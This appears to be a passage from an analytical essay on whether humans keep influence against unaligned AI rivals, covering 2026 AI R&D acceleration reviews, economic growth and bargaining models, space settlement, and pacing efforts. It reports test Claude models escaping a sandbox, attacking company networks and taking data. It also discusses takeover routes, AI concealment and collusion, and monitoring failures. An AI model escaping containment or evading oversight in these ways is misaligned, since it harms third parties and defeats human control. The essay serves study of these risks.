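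METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold set by Anthropic. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

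On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner argues that using forecasts makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. An early warning is more useful to people who want to keep control, but harder for anyone else to check.

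Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it leaves most people having to trust a developer's account of how far it controls its own systems.

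### Taking influence back

In the summer of 2026, some AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. inSüdthüringen's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that test versions of Claude got out of an isolated test environment, accidentally gained internet access, attacked weaknesses in companies' networks and took data. Critics saw this as proof that even companies that promise safety can't fully control highly autonomous systems.

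The incident shows that a system can go well beyond the authority people meant to give it. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's main worry, because a system can break into a network without having the goal of shaping the long-run future. That difference hardly matters to the companies the system attacked. A developer can end a test at once, but it can't make data secret again after a system has taken it.

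Taking influence back from an AI system is much easier before other people depend on it. If a developer finds in internal tests that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its instructions, the developer can hold the model back and lose only the expected sales. Once thousands of businesses relied on the model, withdrawing it would be much harder, and rivals would gain from every day it was unavailable.

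Developers may also notice too late that they need to act. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards, and added a week later that this had happened before. The company also warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it relies more on Claude.

The risk grows if AI systems build their own successors. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could compound and become less understood "until we lose control of them". Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a hidden fault, which every later generation inherits. After ten generations, the current systems have a 9.6% chance of having such a fault. If a generation takes a year, people have time to check it for faults before the next one arrives, but if it takes a week, they have to leave most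 of the checking to AI.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic intends to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems, according to Zinner. This could catch faults that no human reviewer would have time to find. But an AI that comes from the same training as the systems it monitors may share their faults, so the people in charge would still need some way to check it themselves.

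## Whether some values grow faster than others

People with trustworthy AI systems can still lose influence to a rival whose goals lead it to save more or expand faster. How much they lose depends mostly on whether the loss happens once or recurs every year.

### One loss, or a loss every year

Most people care about many things besides the long-term future, while an unaligned AI may care about nothing else. Christiano suggested allowing for this by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run. If humans hold 99% of the world's resources and devote a tenth of them to the long run, they contribute 9.9% of the world's resources to it and the AI contributes 1%. The AI then directs about 9% of the long-run future, roughly nine times its share of resources. If both sides' holdings grow at the same rate from then on, its share stays there and humans keep the other 91%.

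Wei Dai thought this answer was too glib, because if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it.

A lasting difference in growth rates does far more damage. If the holder of the 1% grows at 5% a year and everyone else grows at 4%, then after t years the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is

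(1/99) × (1.05/1.04)ᵗ.

| Years | Share of the party that started with 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 480 | 50% |
| 750 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The majority could easily dismiss the change as noise for the first century, and it has fewer means to respond by the time the change is obvious.

The outcome depends more on the amount of growth than on the number of years. If the two rates were 50% and 40%, the small party would hold half of all resources after about 67 years. But growth can't continue forever. A thousand years at 4% would multiply the majority's resources by about a hundred million billion, and physical limits might stop growth well before then. If growth at that rate ended when the majority's resources had multiplied a million times, the small party would hold 23% of the total. After a trillionfold increase, it would hold 90%.

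### Copying the investments but not the saving

Humans could fall behind in this way even if they copied a rival's investments perfectly. If both sides earn 5% a year, but the AI reinvests all of its returns while humans spend a fifth of theirs, the AI's wealth grows at 5% a year and human wealth grows at 4%. Humans would then fall behind as the table shows.

Whether spending grows with wealth matters as much as the amount spent. In the first year, humans with 99 units earn 4.95 and spend 0.99. If they kept spending 0.99 units a year as they grew richer, they could fund it forever by setting aside 19.8 units at 5%. The remaining 79.2 units would grow as fast as the AI's, whose share would rise to 1.25% and stay there. Food, shelter and medicine for a stable population are fixed costs of this kind, but spending would keep rising if the population or its standard of living grew with the economy.

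People could also reinvest every return on part of their resources and spend the rest as they like. If they protected a tenth, the AI would never get more than the 9% in Christiano's example. If they instead kept spending a fifth of all their returns, the AI would have more than 9% after about 240 years. The loss Christiano describes is therefore a one-time loss only if people set resources aside and nobody spends them, which is difficult to arrange over centuries.

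### Who keeps wealth in a market

Economists study which investors end up with the wealth under the name of market selection. In a simple model, every year is either wet or dry, and investors can buy one claim that pays only in wet years and another that pays only in dry ones. Everyone pays the same price, so an investor who supplied a tenth of the money spent on the winning claim gets a tenth of the payout. Write s for the fraction of their wealth that an investor saves each year, and b for the fraction of those savings that goes on the wet claim. A wet year multiplies the first investor's wealth, relative to the second's, by s₁b₁/(s₂b₂). If wet years have probability p, the logarithm of the ratio changes each year by an average of

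ln(s₁/s₂) + p ln(b₁/b₂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b₁)/(1 − b₂)).

If this is positive, the first investor eventually owns nearly everything. The first term depends only on saving, while the other two depend on how the investors bet. Their sum is highest for an investor who bets a fraction p of their savings on the wet claim.

Suppose 60% of years are wet, and investors can buy claims that pay out in wet years or in dry years. An investor who splits their savings 60–40 between wet and dry claims gains about 11% a year on a rival who saves the same share of their wealth but splits it 80–20. But if the mistaken investor saves 95% of their wealth each year and the accurate one saves only 85%, the extra saving gives the mistaken investor an advantage of about 12% a year, so they slowly pull ahead. Even an investor who knows the odds might put everything on the wet claim to get the highest average payout,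 and lose it all in the first dry year.

This model fixes how much people save. If they choose their own saving, and can buy a claim on every possible course of events, each of them buys until the last unit is just worth its price:

βᵗ × P × u′(c) = λ × q.

β is how much the investor values each year compared with the one before, so patient investors have a higher β. P is the probability they give to some course of events up to year t, and u′(c) is what a little more consumption would be worth to them if it happened. On the other side, q is the price today of one unit delivered in those circumstances, and λ is what money today is worth to them. Dividing one investor's equation by another's gives

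u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = (λ₁/λ₂) × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × (P₂/P₁).

If the two investors agree about the probabilities and the first is more patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. As long as total consumption has a limit, u₁′ can't fall to zero, so u₂′ has to rise without limit, which happens only if the second investor's consumption shrinks to zero. Their attitudes to risk don't affect who wins. If they are equally patient, the one who gives the higher probability to what actually happens has the advantage, by the same reasoning.

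The result can fail when some claims are missing from the market. Someone who wrongly expects a famine may save more than other people. If they can buy famine insurance, the mistake costs them money every year, but if nobody sells it, they keep the extra savings.

It can also fail when the economy keeps growing. An investor's spending then grows at (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the interest rate, ρ is their impatience and γ is how much they dislike uneven spending over time. With an interest rate of 5% and an impatience of 1%, someone with a γ of 1 increases their spending by 4% a year, while an equally patient person with a γ of 2 increases theirs by 2%. The second person expects to be richer later, so they want to spend more now. Market results also don't protect people from a rival that can take what they own.

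A group that copies a rival's investments benefits from the rival's beliefs about what will pay off, but it may still be less willing to wait before spending. An AI that cares only how many paperclips exist at the end has no reason to spend anything earlier, while most people want some of the benefits in their own lifetimes. A philanthropist as patient as the AI would do just as well, so a market that rewards patience would also shift influence among humans, towards those who care most about the distant future.

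Impatient people who spend their savings also lose influence over what the economy produces. Carlsmith points out that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A company that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could both gain greatly from trade in an economy that produced nothing of value to humans.

### Competition that favours some values

Parties that race to colonise the universe, or build huge arsenals because they fear each other, would all be better off if everyone stopped. Carlsmith distinguishes this waste from competition that favours some values over others, which can happen even when nobody wastes anything.

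Arms races and values that give one party an edge call for different remedies. A credible agreement can end an arms race because both sides gain from the agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. An agreement helps much less with a party whose values give it an edge, because that party would give up its advantage and get nothing in return.

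He also distinguishes two kinds of "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of having AI serve good values. One is the extra work of getting an AI to pursue the intended goal. The other comes from the goal itself and would remain even if people had solved alignment perfectly. For example, an AI that faithfully carries out its owner's wish never to deceive anyone will lose some contracts to an AI that lies.

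Carlsmith's clearest case is a set of values he calls *locust-like*. Locusts want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let a party reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would refuse, and so would a paperclip maker, because both need the galaxy for something. They could agree not to burn galaxies, and both would be better off. Locusts would gain nothing from that agreement, because they wanted to burn the galaxy anyway. If they also like having weapons, nobody can negotiate an end to an arms race with them.

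Some bargains would still be possible. If a race or a war might reduce how much the locusts could consume later, they could agree to a border with humans and burn only the resources on their own side. Humans would then keep some territory, but how much would depend on the locusts' strength.

The talk lists other advantages that a rival could have:

- It has no scruples about lying, cheating or stealing.
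- It accepts harmful means, such as suffering, exploitation or tyranny, if they turn out to be the most effective ones.
- It has no frail humans to protect.
- It doesn't care whether its successors share its values, so it spends nothing on making sure that they do.
- It reflects less, and acts in ways that it would reject if it thought about them.
- Its values are easier to persuade people of.

Some human values would slow growth more than others. Protecting people's bodies is close to a fixed expense, which a growing economy can absorb. If the cheapest way to run computers involved suffering, and avoiding it used up a tenth of output every year, humans would grow more slowly than competitors who allowed it, for as long as both were growing. Stopping once to reflect would set people back a little, but they would fall further behind each time if every decision took them longer. Scruples are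 the greatest disadvantage where chances to cheat keep coming up, unless cheats lose the trust of their trading partners.

A listener asked whether these failures might just as easily favour good values. Carlsmith conceded that his method was slightly unfair, since he could pick whichever rival would beat good values, even though that rival may never arise. Agents with bad values can also have scruples or frail bodies. He also doubts that competitors have a single ranking, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Humans would be safe from every such disadvantage only if no possible set of values had an edge over theirs, which he considers a very strong claim.

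Pure locusts may never exist, but milder versions would be enough to cause trouble. An agent that starts to value power a little for its own sake will gather slightly more of it than one that values power only as a means. If this keeps happening, agents that resemble locusts will hold a growing share of influence, even though nobody set out to build them. The usual remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing too strong, but having anyone powerful enough to do that carries its own dangers.

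It is uncertain how bad it would be to lose to locusts. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and nobody knows whether a mind can be that capable without being conscious. Carlsmith thinks a locust world might contain a good deal of consciousness, and possibly some variety and cooperation. But he wouldn't take the chance, because he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible.

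### Racing to settle space

The locust example assumes that burning resources increases speed, but whether it does depends on how settlement works. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlement as an expanding wave, in which "seeds" travel to "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases, only the colonists with the fastest sustainable average speed stay near the front, regardless of what most colonists prefer.

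The effect can occur even when everyone travels at the same speed. Suppose two lineages cross 10 light years at a time, at a tenth of the speed of light, so that each hop takes 100 years. One lineage builds up each new colony for 100 years before launching the next seeds, while the other launches after 50. After 30,000 years, the first lineage has travelled 1,500 light years and the second 2,000. The second has claimed every star in between, so everyone at the frontier descends from people who left their colonies half built. Hanson's *The Great Filter* adds that competition might favour ever faster and riskier probes, since settlers who travel too slowly or stay too long become outnumbered.

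In principle, the settlers could agree to slow down and police the agreement. In a 1998 exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson doubted that this would work, because if law-abiding settlers travel below the maximum speed, the effort needed to catch anyone who slips ahead rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the personalities of the eventual settlers depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups mostly compete.

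Selection works over generations, so it has less effect when there are few of them. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which uses limited resources and has few generations. It raises the question of whether even very aggressive settlers would leave behind significant resources that could be used for other purposes after the race. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe could copy itself and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. If so, a civilisation could launch its whole expansion from home and keep nearly all other resources for later use.

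The speed of light also limits what burning more fuel can achieve. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the faster probe reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years sooner. No amount of extra energy could save more than about another million years, so a locust that burned a galaxy to outrun the faster probe would gain very little time.

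But it might not need much time, if whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy. Christiano's point that a fifty-year delay hardly matters is true of the total humanity could reach, but not necessarily of humanity's share. If a rival's probes leave fifty years earlier and travel just as fast, they reach every galaxy first. A 99% share of the starting resources gives little protection here, because one solar system's resources are enough to send probes everywhere.

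Humans can respond by launching equally fast probes before they have decided how to use the galaxies. The probes would carry instructions to claim territory, defend it and wait for a decision. This is the most literal form of the strategy-stealing assumption, and it works only if people are willing to launch before they finish deciding. A comment on Carlsmith's talk warns that a race to launch could disadvantage people who want to reflect, and make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere. Institutions could also be slow to launch. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that police forces, companies and armies might control the friendly AI systems, and that settling space might be outside their mandate.

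### Whether settlers can keep what they claim

Settling territory first isn't enough if an attacker can later take it using few resources. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) considered a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other 2.5 million light years away in Andromeda. Each can use all the energy in its galaxy, and neither can travel or send signals faster than light.

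The attacker's first weapon is a laser, whose beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The laser can still hit stars and planets because their orbits are predictable, but a habitat that changes course at random every few thousand years could be almost anywhere by then.

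The second weapon is a projectile that travels at around 90% of the speed of light and steers itself towards moving targets as it gets closer. A watchful defender would have up to a quarter of a million years of warning. A small push from a laser is enough to send the projectile past its target into empty space, and takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet has even worse prospects, because it must carry fuel to slow down and its braking engines would be visible for thousands of years.

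Millidge concludes that a prepared civilisation is very hard to dislodge, and that a paperclip maker would end up with more paperclips by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. But defenders have to spread out, keep moving and avoid dense centres of computing, so they think more slowly and use energy less efficiently. Their advantage also shrinks with distance, so attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars or between factions that share a galaxy.

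Millidge isn't a physicist and says he could easily be wrong about details. He puts the energy holding the Earth together at about 10³² joules and the power of a galaxy's lasers at about 10³⁵ watts, and says the lasers could vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds. Those figures imply a millisecond, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, finds more serious errors. For instance, no signal could synchronise lasers across a whole galaxy fast enough to use them as one weapon. It still judges that his conclusion is probably right, though for different reasons.

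If defence has the advantage, the first settlers' claims could last for billions of years. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers that a land grab lasting a few million years could decide how nearly all of the universe is divided. Good defences would therefore protect whatever humans had already claimed, but would also make it almost impossible to recover anything locusts had claimed first.

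One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained might lose about 20% of the future's value. These numbers are a personal judgement with no measurements behind them. The 20% figure also assumes that locusts destroy all of the future's value if attack has the advantage and none of it if defence does. If locusts also claimed a tenth of the galaxies first in the cases where defence has the advantage, the expected loss would be 28%. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and is surprised by how confident other people are about it.

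### Whether selection on values comes to an end

Many writers on AI expect values to stop affecting who gains influence. An agent with enough foresight can see where its preferences put it at a disadvantage, do what a more competitive agent would do, and act on those preferences later. Humans are bad at this because they are impatient, they die, and their children want different things. An AI delegate could wait a million years without being tempted, and copy itself exactly. If everyone appointed such a delegate, the division of influence at that time could last indefinitely.

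A delegate also has to improve itself, or it will fall behind rivals that do. Each time it designs a more capable successor, it has to make sure the successor shares its values. An agent that would accept any successor having power can skip this step. So the advantage Carlsmith describes, of not caring about value drift, could last long after impatience and mortality stop mattering.

A small delay to check each new AI could compound the way a lower saving rate does. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles its owner's resources. A careless party produces one every year, while a careful party spends an extra tenth of a year checking each one. After 11 years, the careless party has doubled its resources 11 times and the careful party 10 times. After 110 years, the careless party is 10 doublings ahead, with about a thousand times the resources.

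That lead is worth less to the careless party because some of its successors no longer share its goals. If 1% of successors fail to inherit those goals in each generation, about a third of the party's resources still serve them after 110 years, far more than serve the careful party's goals. If 10% fail to inherit them, almost none of the resources do, and the careful party has done better by its own values. In this example, skipping the checks leaves the careless party better off by its own values as long as the failure rate is below about 6% per generation. Competition may therefore favour agents that preserve their values fairly well over agents that preserve them perfectly. The successors that don't inherit the original goals also introduce new values for competition to select from.

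Putting one government in charge of everything might not end this process, because its departments and AI systems could still compete for influence within it. Carlsmith similarly asks whether anyone could really shut down selection, since it happens at so many levels at once. But if values keep changing, a future dominated by a single fixed goal, such as making paperclips, also becomes less likely.

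Whether the burden of checking ruins the careful party depends on how many times the parties have to redesign their systems. Exact copies need little checking, and technology may eventually reach a point where nothing is left to improve. If that happened after ten generations, a careless rival that began with 1% of the world's resources would finish one doubling ahead and hold about 2%. If it took a hundred generations, the rival and its successors would finish ten doublings ahead and hold about 91%.

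## Threats, coordination and stopping a rival

Taylor's theorem assumes that no one can change the size of the prize. A party that can destroy the prize can demand more than its share in return for not destroying it, and a large human majority gains almost nothing by making the same threat.

### When a small group can ruin everything

Christiano's example is a group with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to ruin everything unless it gets half. If the majority gives in, it keeps half. If it refuses, it keeps 99% when the group backs down and nothing when the group carries out the threat. If p is the probability that the group would carry out the threat, refusing is worth 0.99 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.5 as long as p is below about 49%.

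If a group threatens to destroy its own resources along with everyone else's, the majority should usually refuse its demands, because few such threats are credible enough to justify giving in. But the group can improve its chances by asking for less.

| Share the group demands | What the majority keeps if it pays | The majority should refuse if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
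| 25% | 75% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% |

If p is 10%, the majority should refuse to hand over half but should agree to a demand for a tenth. Small concessions can also add up. Suppose the group, or others who have seen it succeed, keep demanding 1% of whatever the majority has left, and p is 2% each time. A majority that considered each demand separately would always agree, and after 50 demands it would hold only 60% of the world's resources.

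The majority could make the same threat, but it would be a terrible bet. A group that is certain to carry out its threat risks its 1% for a chance at 50%, so it gains on average if the majority is more than 2% likely to give in. A majority that demanded the group's 1% would risk its own 99%, so it would gain on average only if the group were more than 99% likely to give in. The smaller side has the advantage even if both are equally clever and determined, because it has so little to lose.

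All of this assumes that a group with 1% of the resources can destroy everything. If it could destroy only a tenth of what the majority owns, the majority should never give up more than that tenth, even if the threat was certain to be carried out. No one knows whether total destruction will be possible. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light. If someone with few resources could set it off, humans would have to police every place where anyone might try.

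### Refusing on principle

The majority could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it. Suppose a majority that always gave in would certainly face a demand for half, and keep only 50%. If it never gave in, there might still be a 4% chance that a rival made the demand and carried out the threat, but the majority would keep 95% on average.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats has to be extremely reliable. If a threat is worth making at a 2% chance of success, a majority that gives in 5% of the time won't deter it. Standing firm is also hardest when the threat is real. Once a determined rival has made its demand, the policy has already failed to deter it, and giving in would save half of everything. A rival that expects the majority to reason this way will make the demand.

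The majority could remove the temptation by handing the decision to an AI that is unable to pay. But a rival can also bind itself, for example by building a machine that destroys everything unless someone pays. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining during the Cold War, stressed that a party can gain strength by tying its own hands. Here is what the majority and the rival would each get if both could do so:

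| | Rival stays flexible | Rival binds itself to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Majority stays flexible | 99 and 1 | 50 and 50 |
| Majority binds itself to refuse | 99 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If neither side can see what the other has done, the majority never gains by committing itself. If the rival is flexible, the majority gets 99 whether or not it commits, and if both have committed, it loses everything. Committing helps only if the rival finds out in time to be deterred. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early and publicly, but if both do so at the same moment, they lose everything. This pressure to commit early is a problem for people who want to gather influence first and make their important decisions later.

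People also have to agree on what counts as a threat. A government collects taxes partly by threatening to imprison people who don't pay, but taxes also pay for things that everyone needs and few would fund alone. Someone who refused to pay on principle wouldn't deter the government, which would arrest them. In other cases there is nobody to deter. A person who avoids a taboo subject for fear of an angry crowd can't change the crowd's behaviour by speaking up.

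Offering the rival something safer may be an easier way to make threats unattractive. This works best if the rival is *risk-averse* about resources, meaning it would rather have a modest amount for certain than gamble for a huge one. Suppose an AI values 2% of the world's resources 90% as much as all of them. If humans offer it 2%, it should try to take everything only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that valued every unit equally would try if its chance was above 2%.

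*Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought, argues for training AIs to be risk-averse. Humans could afford to pay such AIs, the payments would hardly help them take over, and humans could earn a reputation for paying. Risk aversion may also be a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world. But the plan depends on training, and developers who failed to give an AI the goals they intended might also fail to give it the intended attitude to risk.

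### Recklessness and free-riding

A party can gain from its willingness to take risks even if it threatens no one. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption illustrated this with a two-player game between players here called Carol and Dan. Carol values her own win at 3 and Dan's at 2, because she likes much of what he would do. Dan values his own win at 3 and Carol's at 0. Both value ruin at 0.

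Carol moves first. She can surrender, pass, or take a gamble that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining everything. If she passes, Dan gets the same three choices, and if he passes too, they toss a coin for the prize.

To solve the game, we start with Dan's turn. Gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and passing is worth 1.5, so he will gamble. If Carol passes, she can expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Gambling would be worth 1.8 to her, but surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders and Dan gets the whole prize. She loses because she cares about what happens if Dan wins. Better negotiation wouldn't help her, since nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted.

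A small party may also take risks that would be foolish for a large one. Suppose a new technology multiplies its user's resources by ten but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. A party that uses it and starts with 1 of the world's 100 units of resources will hold 10 of 109 if all goes well. Counting the chance of ruin, its average share rises from 1% to 8.3%, while everyone else's falls from 99% to 82%. The small party may dislike ruin as much as anyone else, but it bears very little of the loss. If 99 other human groups did the same and the risks were independent, the world would have less than a one in 30,000 chance of surviving.

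Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because he thinks people could wipe out humanity far more easily on purpose than by mistake. If a technology could destroy the world by accident, someone could also use it to do so deliberately. Humans would need protection against such people anyway, and the same protection should prevent most accidents. Wei Dai replied that people who want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, might build AIs with that goal, and that the essay hadn't listed this as a separate problem. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought this problem might be worth separating from recklessness.

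His reason for optimism assumes that humans can stop others from using dangerous technologies. Stopping them is probably the right response to the technology in the example, but a majority that does this is no longer copying its rival.

Preventing catastrophes also takes resources, and small parties can leave others to provide them. In the earlier example, humans spent 10 units on a precaution and an AI with a 1% share contributed nothing, but the shares hardly changed. The AI gains much more if humans have to keep spending. Suppose both sides' resources grow at the same rate, except that humans spend 1% of theirs every year on prevention. After 300 years, the AI's share rises from 1% to 17%. As before, humans can't solve this by copying the AI's behavior. They would have to make it contribute its part, which again requires some power over it.

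### Acting as one group

Unaligned AIs could gain an advantage by joining forces more easily than humans can. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they could build a joint successor that tries to maximise

w × (number of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (number of staples),

where the weight w reflects how strong each was to begin with. Two AIs that had each been spending a fifth of their resources on guarding against the other would then have 25% more to spend on everything else. They could merge in this way only if each could check what the successor really wanted. Researchers can't yet read the goals of trained AI systems reliably, so the advantage may be smaller than the formula suggests.

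Humans who haven't decided what they want can't write down a formula, but they can still agree on a procedure. Suppose one group has 30 units and another has 10, and by working together they could turn the combined 40 into 52.

The simplest agreement is to divide the gain equally. Each group gets 6 more units, and they end up with 36 and 16. Neither has to explain what it will do with its units, but they need to trust each other's accounts and have some way to enforce the division after the work is done. They also have to agree on what each would have had without the other, and threats can change this. Suppose the smaller group can destroy 12 of the larger group's units by giving up 2 of its own. Without an agreement, they might be left with 18 and 8. Cooperation now gains them 26 units, or 13 each, and they end up with 31 and 21, so the smaller group gets 5 more units than it would have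 without the threat, even though it destroys nothing.

Some things can't be divided, such as control of a single powerful AI. The groups could hold a lottery for control in which the larger one has a 75% chance of winning and the smaller one 25%, in proportion to their resources. On average, they would get 39 and 13 of the 52 units. The lottery would work only if both groups believed that the draw was fair and that the loser would accept the result despite having nothing left to protect. People who mainly want a safe life on Earth wouldn't accept a 75% chance of losing everything for a chance at more galaxies than they could use. The groups could address this by setting aside enough for everyone's basic needs before the draw.

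The groups could also pool their resources under an AI that serves them both, and hold votes that can overrule particular uses. Undecided people might like this option best, because they can object to a use when it comes up without having stated their goals beforehand. It also requires the most trust, because members have to believe that the AI will tell them what it is doing and obey the votes, and that nobody will manipulate the voters. If votes are in proportion to resources, the larger group can always outvote the smaller one. Giving each group a veto would prevent this, but either group could then threaten to block a use unless it got concessions, so members would face threats from inside their own coalition.

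Votes also take time. The groups could limit the delay by voting only on uses that are hard to reverse, such as consuming a star, and letting the AI handle routine business. Where they drew the line would matter a lot, because an AI or a faction that wanted to avoid a vote would try to describe its plans as routine.

Aligned AI could make all these agreements easier to enforce, since the groups could ask it to keep the accounts, run the lottery or count the votes. But both groups would need to be able to check the AI, because each might trust its own AI completely and have no reason to trust the other's.

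### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Humans with 99% of the world's resources could try to stop an unaligned AI by refusing to sell it computer chips, cutting off its electricity, or seizing the buildings it runs in. If that worked, it wouldn't matter that they couldn't copy its threats or gambles. An AI with 1% of the resources couldn't do the same to the humans in an open contest.

However, the people or machines behind an unaligned AI might hide its existence. The majority then wouldn't know it had an opponent, while the AI would know exactly whom it was up against. A hidden rival with a weapon that could kill everyone might win the whole future from a starting share of 1%, so the majority needs to watch for rivals before it has seen any.

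Even a known rival may be hard to stop, because defence often takes different skills from attack. An attacker can break into a computer by finding one flaw in its operating system, but a defender has to deal with all of them. The team behind the operating-system kernel seL4 tried to do this by proving mathematically that large classes of attack were impossible. Someone who copied the attacker's research would get good at finding flaws but wouldn't have a secure system. Similarly, knowing how to design a deadly virus isn't enough to protect everyone from it.

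Commenters disagree about whether rapid growth helps attackers more than defenders. One thought that exponential economic growth aided by AI would help both about equally. Another feared that the worst actors would be the first to grow as fast as possible, because more responsible people would hesitate to cover the Moon in factories or upset the world's balance of power.

The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two further disadvantages for defenders. They have to obey the law, while a hostile AI can ignore it. And an attacker that wins in any one area sufficient for a takeover, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, can then overcome the rest of the defence. The post recommends several layers of protection, so that an attack has to get through all of them.

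Suppose an AI could take over in any of five ways, and humans have three independent layers of defence against each. If every layer stops 80% of attacks, an attack gets through all three 0.8% of the time, and an AI that tries all five ways has about a 4% chance of success. But if the layers all rely on copies of the same AI model, one flaw could make them fail together. An attack would then get through 20% of the time, and an AI that tried all five ways would have a 67% chance of success. Adding layers therefore helps much less if they have the same weaknesses. The post concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that rivals could threaten human survival even if people had solved alignment.

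### What stopping rivals costs

Carlsmith compares stopping rivals before they grow strong to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. To keep out rivals that have an advantage, such as locusts, an authority might have to ban the creation of certain kinds of agent and limit space settlement, population growth, new technology and weapons. It would also need great foresight and have to prevent both conflicts among its members and attacks from outside.

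An authority with that much power could become a tyranny. It could also be incompetent, or act like a guild that protects its members by keeping everyone else out. Carlsmith warns that people who favour central control usually imagine their preferred version, which they may not get. He also worries about stagnation, because a world that has shut down competition might stop experimenting and learning.

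Suppose humans expect to keep 80% of the future if they compete with their rivals, and 99% if a single authority stops those rivals and doesn't keep everything for itself. People should then prefer competition if the chance of the authority keeping everything is above about 19%. This threshold would be higher if competition could also end in extinction, and lower if the authority's rules made everyone poorer.

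The rules themselves would also limit the options of people who want flexible influence. A ban on settling space would keep locusts out of distant galaxies, but it would keep humans out too, leaving them with 99% of a much smaller future. A group that hasn't decided what it wants will find it hard to judge which options it can safely give up. It should at least prefer temporary restrictions to permanent ones, although a permanent ban may be easier to enforce.

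Some people hope that little control will be necessary because free societies tend to outcompete tyrannies, but Carlsmith points out that the evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political systems. Some control may be unavoidable anyway, since people would also want to stop anyone from deliberately creating suffering or spreading instructions for a weapon that could kill everyone. He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the risks. His argument is strongest for narrow bans on things that hardly anyone has a good reason to want.

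### Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

Leading AI companies compete with each other, but in 2026 they discussed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,171 employees of these companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

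Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. However, the companies have done much less to bind themselves to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow development but kept releasing their most advanced models, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control", 2026).

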